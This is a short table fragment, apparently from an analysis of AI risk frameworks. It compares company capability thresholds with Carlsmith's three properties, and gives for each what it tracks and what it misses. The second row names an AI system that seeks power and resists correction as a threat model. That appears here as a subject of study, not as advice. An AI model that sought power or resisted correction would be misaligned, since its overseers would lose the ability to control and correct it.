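| Company thresholds | Specific help with weapons, hacking or AI research | Misuse and rapid change in the listed fields | Harm in unlisted fields, or by routes the wording leaves out |
| Carlsmith's three properties | Planning with powerful skills and an understanding of power | A system seeks power and resists correction | Misuse of systems without goals, and reckless agents that don't seek power |
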